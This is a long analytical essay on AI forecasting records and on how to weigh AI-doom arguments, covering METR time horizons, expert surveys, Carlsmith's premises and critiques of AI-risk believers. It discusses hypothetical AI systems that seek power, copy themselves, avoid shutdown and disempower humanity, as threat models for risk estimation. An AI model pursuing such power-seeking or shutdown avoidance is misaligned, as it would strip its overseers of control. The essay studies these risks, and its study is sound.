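The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's fourth survey, from the end of 2025. The survey included forecasts for a benchmark (a standard test) of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, the level expected for 2030. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had solved three of the fifteen between them. A test this small can make progress look more sudden than it was.

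Between 2025 and spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040, while the public's estimates hardly changed. The institute used a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

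The same survey covered "time horizons", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds with a given probability. When the survey opened on April 20, the best AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. The surveyed experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

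METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's usual headline figure is for 50 percent success, so this can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts, which were for 80 percent. For GPT-5 in 2025, the task length at 50 percent success was about five and a half times the length at 80 percent. If that ratio still held, 40 hours at 50 percent would correspond to about 7 hours at 80 percent. The median expert had expected 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

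A straight line on METR's chart of AI time horizons does not mean that each step was equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

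The tasks also favor work that a computer can check. METR added some that need judgment, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models, including the two best on its own index of ability, on real tasks from its staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow practical effects better than the mathematics does.

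### How the people who expected more have done

Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most respondents read the site's newsletter or followed it on social media. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The group behind the *AI 2027* scenario helped write the review.

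| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
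| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, and if anything guessed too low. Even they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Their clearest overestimate was of public concern about technology. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected them later. Someone can predict benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about how soon high scores will lead to a machine that can do everything.

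*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), readers compared the scenario with METR's results for GPT-5. One curve in its forecast had AI completing four-hour tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 reached that success rate only on 25-minute tasks. The best model was still at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, so that curve was at least four months too early. The scenario also had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench by late summer 2025, when the best score was about 75 percent. As the table shows, the best score was still below 81 percent at the end of the year.

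Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland pushed their dates back. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now usually said "around 2030". Epoch notes that Lifland had a median of about 2031 for artificial general intelligence. An error of several months is a fairly good result for a forecast that most experts considered absurdly fast. But the boldest claims in *AI 2027* are about what happens after AI takes over AI research, and these early scores don't test them.

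Leaders of the field have a worse record on bold public predictions. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from an anonymous website called the AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win an olympiad gold medal. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its results are weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

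Prominent skeptics have also made badly wrong predictions. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, by the programmer Dan Luu, reviews the predictions of the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had come across. It covers a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a writer, called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30 percent higher than a year earlier. Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew quickly. A blog post about the review, *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, says that Luu found one wrong prediction after another. Luu had earlier reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found them mostly wrong too.

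Luu's detailed example is about business, and a company's profits are weak evidence about what its AI can do. Zitron is also only one person, and Luu chose him because he is famous. His record is a reason to stop citing him as an authority on the numbers, but it doesn't discredit more careful skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Why good scores don't settle the argument about doom

The most accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament were not reliably more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of those risks, every correlation was close to zero. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance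 and experts 9 percent.

Faster progress mainly supports the doom argument's first premise, that somebody will build superintelligence, which limits how much it can change the conclusion. In spring 2026 the panel's median superforecaster already gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If someone gave the first premise 80 percent and extinction 0.38 percent, becoming certain of the premise would multiply the extinction estimate by 1/0.8, raising it to only about 0.48 percent. The estimate could rise by a larger factor for someone who had considered superintelligence unlikely. Early arrival could also make the later premises more likely by leaving less time to make AI safe, but a forecaster has to argue for that separately.

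Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof is worse news than this. In the post that Zvi quotes, he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade but could be enriched further by the same process. Williams considers this possible but thinks the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. METR's judgment tasks give Williams's doubt some support for now. Neither view is evidence about what goals a more capable system would have.

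In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could settle the disagreement over AI risk. Its study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all domain experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on reading, forecasting and debate, and the median worried participant spent 31.

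The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each could summarize the other's arguments well.

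The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, though a particular answer could have a larger effect. In one of the institute's illustrations, a skeptic puts the risk at 1 percent and thinks a certain warning sign has a 20 percent chance of appearing. The skeptic would raise the estimate to 3.37 percent if the sign appeared and lower it to 0.41 percent if it didn't.

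After eight weeks of discussion, the skeptics and the worried group still disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Behind these disagreements were different reference classes, which the discussion had not reconciled. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

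The skeptics and the worried group were closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and counted a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent. The forecasts to 2100 counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe, so they excluded a future in which AI permanently took control but left many people alive and prosperous. A LessWrong reader who broadly agreed with the worried group thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

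Several skeptics also objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. One called a 1 percent risk high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity the same way they would to a 25 percent chance.

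## When should a detailed argument outweigh a track record?

The skeptics and worried forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 still disagreed at the end about how far to trust an argument with many steps. A short formula makes that disagreement easier to examine. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability must also cover the chance that the argument is wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

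P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it isn't. "Sound" means only that the argument's account of how things work is accurate enough for the purpose, so a sound argument can still leave the outcome uncertain.

As a made-up example, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 50 percent if the doom argument is sound and 1 percent if it is not. Someone who gives the argument a 20 percent chance of being sound should put the total risk at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 11 percent.

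| Chance that the argument is sound | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 25.5% |
| 80% | 40.2% |

Someone who accepts the 50 and 1 percent figures can put the total risk below 2 percent only if they are at least about 98 percent sure that the argument is wrong. Being unconvinced by it isn't enough. A skeptic can also reject the 50 percent figure. If a sound argument implied a risk of only 5 percent, a 20 percent chance that it is sound would give a total of 1.8 percent.

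Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with very small risk estimates. If a report gives a risk of one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster would then be one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million. They note that doubt also lowers very high estimates. Someone who is 70 percent sure of an argument that implies a 95 percent chance of doom should estimate the risk at about 67 percent, if it would be 1 percent were the argument wrong. Arguments for safety need the same correction. If an argument implies a 0.1 percent risk, but has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 10 percent, the overall risk is about 1.1 percent.

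### How could anyone estimate soundness?

One approach is to look at how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Serious errors must be more common than that, because many flawed papers are never retracted. These rates are of little use for judging the doom argument, because it concerns machines nobody has built, and the argument can't be checked against data in the same way.

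Earlier warnings and long-range forecasts are a closer comparison. How often similar arguments held up can inform P(A), and how often disasters happened even when the argument for them was wrong can inform P(X|not A). Both estimates depend on the reference class. If Landau-Taylor is right that doomsday warnings usually go wrong when someone adds a date, "superintelligence could kill everyone" belongs to a class with a better record than "superintelligence will kill everyone by 2030". Someone who has already lowered P(A) because of the failures in their chosen class shouldn't lower the final answer again for the same reason, since that would count those failures twice.

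Another approach is to look for the weak part of the argument. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

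The doom argument involves almost no calculation, and its theory, that power helps with most goals, is fairly plausible. Its model seems to be the most doubtful part, since it has to describe what goals training actually produces and how capable systems would pursue them. Carlsmith concedes something similar in his replies to comments on his report, where he gives some probability to the idea that the usual way of thinking about AI systems, as rational agents maximizing something, "is misguided somehow".

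Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. The safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the analysis. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. If Thomas is right that survival is evidence after all, the gap was smaller than it looked, so even experts' judgments about whether an argument is sound can be disputed.

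Independent arguments for the same conclusion help, because one may be right even if another is wrong. A later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole gave three reasons for safety, each of which would matter only if the ones before it were wrong. Believers in AI doom also have several arguments. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, adds deliberate misuse, a single rogue system with a terrible weapon, and a gradual loss of control as people are outcompeted. These are reasons to set P(X|not A) above 1 percent. But they aren't fully independent, because most of them also require AI far more capable than today's.

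### Carlsmith's six premises

Many skeptics object that the doom argument needs too many things to be true. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith addressed this objection by estimating the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. His argument is about AI systems that can plan strategically but need not be superintelligent.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
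| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
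| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 percent but didn't give new probabilities for the individual premises. Someone who now considers the first two premises settled and keeps his original probabilities for the other four also gets about 10 percent.

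He also warned readers against relying on the exact figure. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He had two doubts from the outside view. First, the whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions usually turn out wrong. Second, most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers, so anyone who discounts further for them may be counting them twice.

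### Does multiplying stages make anything look unlikely?

Yudkowsky thinks this method is misleading and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent.

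The original 2 percent may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's more likely mistake was to imagine the later stages without asking what the world would have to be like for Trump to have passed the earlier ones. Yudkowsky adds that people forget alternative routes to an outcome and avoid assigning probabilities near 100 percent. Someone who never goes above 80 percent for any stage can't give the conclusion of a six-stage argument more than about 26 percent, however good the argument is, and a motivated skeptic can lower that figure further by adding stages.

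Treating related premises as independent can make an argument look much less likely than it is. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three premises independently has a 90 percent chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Each premise then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But the actual chance that all three are true is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or about 36.5 percent. The correct numbers to multiply are 50, 82 and 89 percent, because each premise that turns out true is evidence that control is hard, which makes the next premise more likely.

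The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog may have made this mistake in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, and Harms answers the review at length. The blogger gave a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30 percent chance that better methods then fail too, a 40 percent chance that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that the AI could defeat humanity. The product is 2.6 percent, which the blogger called a "totally fucking insane" risk to run. The blogger knew about Yudkowsky's objection and said that each number assumed the earlier failures. But the failure of ordinary training would suggest that the problem is hard, so better methods should be less likely to work. Raising their chance of failure from 30 to 60 percent would double the total. The blogger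 separately put the chance of disaster through misuse at 8 percent, so the longest calculation covered the smaller risk.

Carlsmith's numbers hold up better. He gives his fifth premise, that humanity loses all its power, only a 40 percent chance even if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. That much damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still very far from a total loss of power, and he expected such a disaster to provoke a strong response. He might have revised the 40 percent sharply if he had watched the first four premises come true, as Silver's readers had to do with Trump's chances. That is a reason to be very uncertain about the number, but it doesn't show that it was too low.

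Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He chose these numbers to be consistent with the longer version, so this wasn't much of a test. Soares (2021) provides a better one in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he gave the same three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent and got 77 percent. Both men used three premises, so the number of premises can't explain why one answer is about seventeen times the other. The largest part of the gap comes from the last premise, that misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity, where Soares's number is nearly five times Carlsmith's.

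Splitting an outcome into stages can also make doom look too likely. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent sounds confident. Over the century, those yearly risks compound to a 63 percent chance of extinction.

Yudkowsky is right about these mistakes, but he seems to go too far when he calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology". The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is true, and a single overall guess can hide the same assumptions from scrutiny. Kahneman and Tversky's planners made the opposite mistake by overlooking how many things had to go right. A calculation like Carlsmith's is useful as an estimate of one route to catastrophe, provided its author reconsiders each premise as if the earlier ones had happened and then adds the other routes.

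### Should people act on arguments they can't refute?

Most people will never check Carlsmith's premises. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) that they are usually right not to act on a strange argument, even if they can't find anything wrong with it. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and found him completely convincing. Then he read the rebuttals and found those convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks finally helped, because they were just as persuasive and contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field and should accept what professors of archaeology said.

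If a person finds false arguments convincing as often as true ones, then under Bayes' rule being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the person should keep the prior. This argument is strong for someone who has read one book about AI doom, but weaker for someone who can test parts of the case, and Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. It also works best where there are reliable experts to fall back on. Doctors can safely ignore an exciting new study because other people will repeat it and review the results, but there is no equivalent process for superintelligence. Alexander is glad that some people follow arguments to odd conclusions because, although they are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

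Karnofsky gives strange arguments limited influence. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), written for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, contrasts two ways of making a decision. Sequence thinking follows one chain of reasoning, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the result. Cluster thinking looks at the decision from several angles, such as expert opinion, the record of similar projects and the chain of reasoning itself. It gives more weight to the angles more likely to survive further scrutiny, so an uncertain chain can't dominate the decision, however large the stakes it implies.

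Karnofsky's main worry is that one missing or badly estimated link can ruin a chain. Robin Hanson once justified signing up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) with ten propositions, each of which he considered 50 to 80 percent likely. If one of them really had a 1 in 100,000 chance, his estimate would be far too high. Karnofsky thinks people forget conditions that a plan depends on, which makes unusual plans look better than they are. Yudkowsky thinks people forget routes to an outcome, which makes unusual outcomes look less likely than they are. Both are right that lists leave things out, but neither can say in general which omission is larger. Karnofsky also quotes Silver in support of combining several models, though a year later Silver used a single chain of stages in his forecast about Trump.

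Karnofsky defends cluster thinking as a way to make decisions and says it often leaves a person's beliefs undefined. Limiting how much an argument affects a decision is different from calling its conclusion improbable. Someone could follow his advice, give AI doom a 10 percent chance and still refuse to let it outweigh everything else. He also thinks a chain of reasoning should prevail when people have studied its steps so thoroughly that there is little left to learn, as in much of engineering. He had wrongly dismissed some views about the most worrying global catastrophic risks as naive logic, then found that they rested on more research than he had assumed.

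Nick Beckstead developed many of his ideas in conversation with Karnofsky. In *Common sense as a prior*, he recommends believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they wanted to be accurate and had your evidence. He suggests choosing these people by signs of trustworthiness that most people would accept, such as success in a competitive field, because the thinkers who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. The group's current opinion is the starting point, and someone with unusual evidence can depart from it, but should first see whether such people find the evidence persuasive.

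Winning a debate isn't enough for a detailed argument to outweigh a track record. Beckstead imagines the world's best creationist debater easily beating a high-school student who believes in evolution. The student should hardly change their mind, because a skilled debater could beat them arguing for either side. Showing that common sense is often wrong about a subject isn't enough either, unless you have reason to think you are wrong less often.

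The 2023 debate was close to the test Beckstead proposes, since most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried group barely changed their minds, which by his standard counts against very high estimates of the risk. The skeptics didn't persuade the worried group either. Beckstead thinks his approach is least reliable when people won't consider the arguments, or when a bet against common sense could bring a huge gain, has little downside and will soon be settled. Neither condition holds here, since the skeptics considered the arguments at length and a bet on extinction won't be settled soon.

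In his reply to Beckstead, Yudkowsky accepted common sense as a starting point but objected to any rule that would stop people from moving far from it. He compared such rules to programming languages that try to make bad programs impossible to write. He thought people could reason badly under any rule, and that the most anyone could do was give them better tools. For example, he thought educated opinion might give a 40 percent chance that quantum mechanics describes a single world rather than many. After considering the arguments, he put the chance below 1 percent. Beckstead, using his own method, put it between 15 and 50 percent, and Yudkowsky was satisfied with an update of that size.

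So they disagree mainly about how much an argument should change someone's mind and who should judge its strength, and less about deference. Yudkowsky's best point is that deferring still takes judgment, because someone has to decide whom to trust and what those people would conclude. But people who trust their own judgment need some way to learn when it fails. Yudkowsky had doubted that physicists would find the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in the 1960s, and when they found it he acknowledged that he would have done better by deferring to them. He asked Beckstead for more predictions like this that could be tested soon.

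### When each approach works

Track records deserve the most weight when the precedents are close and nothing important has changed. Both conditions held for Kahneman's textbook team, whose detailed plan added almost no information beyond the history of other teams. A track record deserves less weight after a visible break in the trend, as happened when AI agents joined the mathematicians working on the Millennium problems.

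Fast feedback builds a track record and also corrects people who reason about causes, which is why an engineer's calculation can outweigh the fact that nobody has built a particular bridge before. Where feedback on the main question is impossible, Ord and colleagues recommend testing an argument on smaller, more common cases, as scientists can do with asteroid impacts. They also recommend having others reach the result independently, and having one team attack the assessment while another defends it.

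The first premise of the doom argument, that somebody will build superintelligence, now meets several of the conditions for relying on detailed reasoning. AI's abilities have broken with earlier trends, and forecasters get new results every month. The premises about goals meet fewer of these conditions. Researchers can test whether today's systems resist correction or seek resources, and the argument's causal model will deserve more trust if those tests keep predicting how the next generation behaves, and less if they keep failing to. MIRI denies that good behavior in weak systems is strong evidence about how strong ones will behave, but if no result from weaker systems could count against the model, such results can't do much to support it either.

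There is no close precedent or feedback for the last premise, that humanity would lose a conflict with superintelligence. Beckstead's and Karnofsky's caution is most useful here, because no one has shown that their judgment is reliable on such a question. But caution doesn't justify a tiny estimate of the risk. If the risk is 50 percent when the argument is sound and 1 percent when it isn't, as assumed earlier, even a 5 percent chance that the argument is sound more than triples the risk, from 1 percent to about 3.5 percent.

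## Is it evidence against the worry that it looks odd?

People can reject AI doom without examining its premises, because it sounds like science fiction and some of its believers seem strange. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski defended this reaction in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, which he published on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016).

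Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. You talk to them for an hour and can't find anything wrong with their case, so on the inside view you should join them. But you also notice that they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so on the outside view you conclude they are a cult.

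He says he is very easy to persuade. In his twenties he used to drive home through the Vermont woods listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced a UFO was about to abduct him. Stories about AI taking over give him the same feeling. He cites Alexander's essay on strange arguments and wonders whether very clever people are especially vulnerable to the argument about AI.

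This is a looser outside view than Kahneman's. Kahneman asked how similar projects had turned out, whereas Cegłowski looks at "the form and the context" of a claim without counting cases. The implied reference class is groups that look like cults and expect the world to change completely, and such groups have usually been wrong.

The robes matter less in his example than they seem to. Two astronomers in suits would also struggle to convince you that a UFO was coming, and if the robed visitors said they smelled gas in your hallway, you would check the stove. You would doubt the UFO claim mostly because its prior probability is so low, and past cases don't show that superintelligence should have a prior that low.

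### Which complaints are about truth?

Cegłowski introduces his outside arguments by asking what kind of person you become if you sincerely believe in superintelligence. That question concerns the consequences of the belief, but some of his answers also bear on whether the danger is real.

| Complaint | What he describes | Does it bear on whether the danger is real? |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Multiplying tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives makes every other problem look trivial | No, it concerns how to respond to a small risk |
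| Megalomania | Believers try to take over the world before an AI can | No |
| Transhumanist beliefs | The worry comes with nanotechnology, uploaded minds, resurrection and settling the galaxy | Yes, if believers accept wild claims too easily |
| Likeness to religion | A godlike being, an urgent mission, a need for money and several routes to immortality | Yes, if these attractions explain the belief better than evidence does |
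| Rewards for outlandishness | Enthusiasts give more credit to stranger ideas | Yes, because such a group would tend to spread false ideas |
| Imitating the AI they fear | Believers scheme, manipulate people and seek power | Only if they are projecting their own character onto machines |

The last complaint refers to Bostrom's list of six abilities an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski thinks believers in Silicon Valley treat the list as a checklist for themselves. His main example is Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator at the time and now runs OpenAI. Cegłowski compares such people to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who mistake their own shadows on the tent for a monster.

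In January 2017 Matthew Gray answered the talk point by point in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. He doubted that people working on AI alignment were more manipulative than other programmers. He added that nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear security by judging the temperament of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. As for outlandishness, Gray thought researchers engaged more with Bostrom's arguments than with Kurzweil's because Bostrom's were better reasoned. Neither he nor Cegłowski offered data on how believers behave.

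Gray also pointed out that beliefs that cluster together are still separate beliefs. Someone can think AI alignment is important and also think that nanotechnology won't work or that settling the galaxy would be a waste. However, the clustering may be evidence, depending on its cause. If superintelligence would greatly speed up research, anyone who expects it has a reason to expect other startling inventions too, so those beliefs are weak evidence about the person's judgment. Beliefs unrelated to AI, such as a belief in telepathy, would be a worse sign.

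### Some people really can fly

Against the outside view as a whole, Gray argues that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but some people can. Anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because of the psychology of earlier dreamers would have lost. He makes the same point about Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist whom many people credit with saving a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted he would do this, someone taking the outside view would have dismissed him along with everyone else who made such claims.

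These examples show that the outside view misses rare exceptions, which Kahneman and Tversky had already conceded, but not that it is usually wrong. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers would have won almost every other bet against would-be aviators. Gray says that missing every "first" is acceptable when little is at stake in an experiment, but a fatal flaw when a lot is. That is a good reason to investigate a strange warning, but it doesn't make the warning more likely to be true.

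His better point is that a good objection should work better against false claims than against true ones, which is the same idea as a likelihood ratio. You can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but the objection that the clown's sum implies 0 = 1 works only against the second.

### How much likelier is the oddness if the worry is false?

Some of the features that look cult-like follow from the claim itself. If superintelligence really were about to kill everyone, the people who noticed would say the fate of the world was at stake and ask for money. Sincere believers in a false danger would do the same, so urgency and fundraising are almost no evidence either way. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the apocalyptic claims of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. Someone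 who judged these groups only by how alarmed they sounded would have no reason to trust the climate scientists more than the evangelicals.

Other features don't follow from the claim, such as giving status to whoever has the strangest idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of communities formed around a true warning behave this way, compared with 60 percent of those formed around a false one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so someone who had put the risk at 10 percent would lower it to about 5 percent (from odds of 1:9 to 1:18).

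To bring an estimate down from 10 percent to 1 percent, the odd features would have to be 11 times as likely if the worry is false as if it is true. Nobody has counted how often they accompany true and false warnings, but 11 seems too high. Even a true warning will attract strange people at first if it sounds strange, because conventional people have more to lose by repeating it. Counting many odd features adds little evidence, since one close-knit social circle could produce all of them. Most people who worry about AI don't live in a compound or speak in unison, and the absence of these features is slight evidence in their favor.

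### Is it a religion?

Religion scholars have examined the resemblance in more detail. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robotics and AI. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, describes how Moravec and Kurzweil complain that human bodies learn slowly, forget and die. They expect that people will upload their minds into machines and that accurate simulations will bring back the dead. Kurzweil has called this work a "spiritual quest".

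Geraci wrote mainly about optimists. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, he called the apocalyptic story "deeply, profoundly hopeful". The doom argument offers its believers no reward, because they would die along with everyone else. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan distinguishes a religious apocalypse, in which good finally triumphs, from human extinction, after which the universe carries on with nobody left to care about good or evil.

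The hope and the fear do overlap, though. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, discusses people who expect a "Singularity", when machines smarter than humans begin rapidly improving themselves. He quotes a defense from Wikipedia, which he presumes one of them added, that lists differences from the Christian Rapture, including "no insider privilege". But Hughes says most believers in the Singularity expect to be among the lucky people who merge with the machines. Moynihan notes that some people who fear AI also hope a well-aligned one would settle all of humanity's great questions. The comparison with religion therefore fits the hope for a perfect future better than the prediction of doom.

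Geraci tries to explain why these ideas are popular and sets aside whether they are accurate. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto traditions helped people accept robots without expecting salvation from them. This suggests that upbringing influences which stories about machines people find believable.

### Explaining a belief without refuting it

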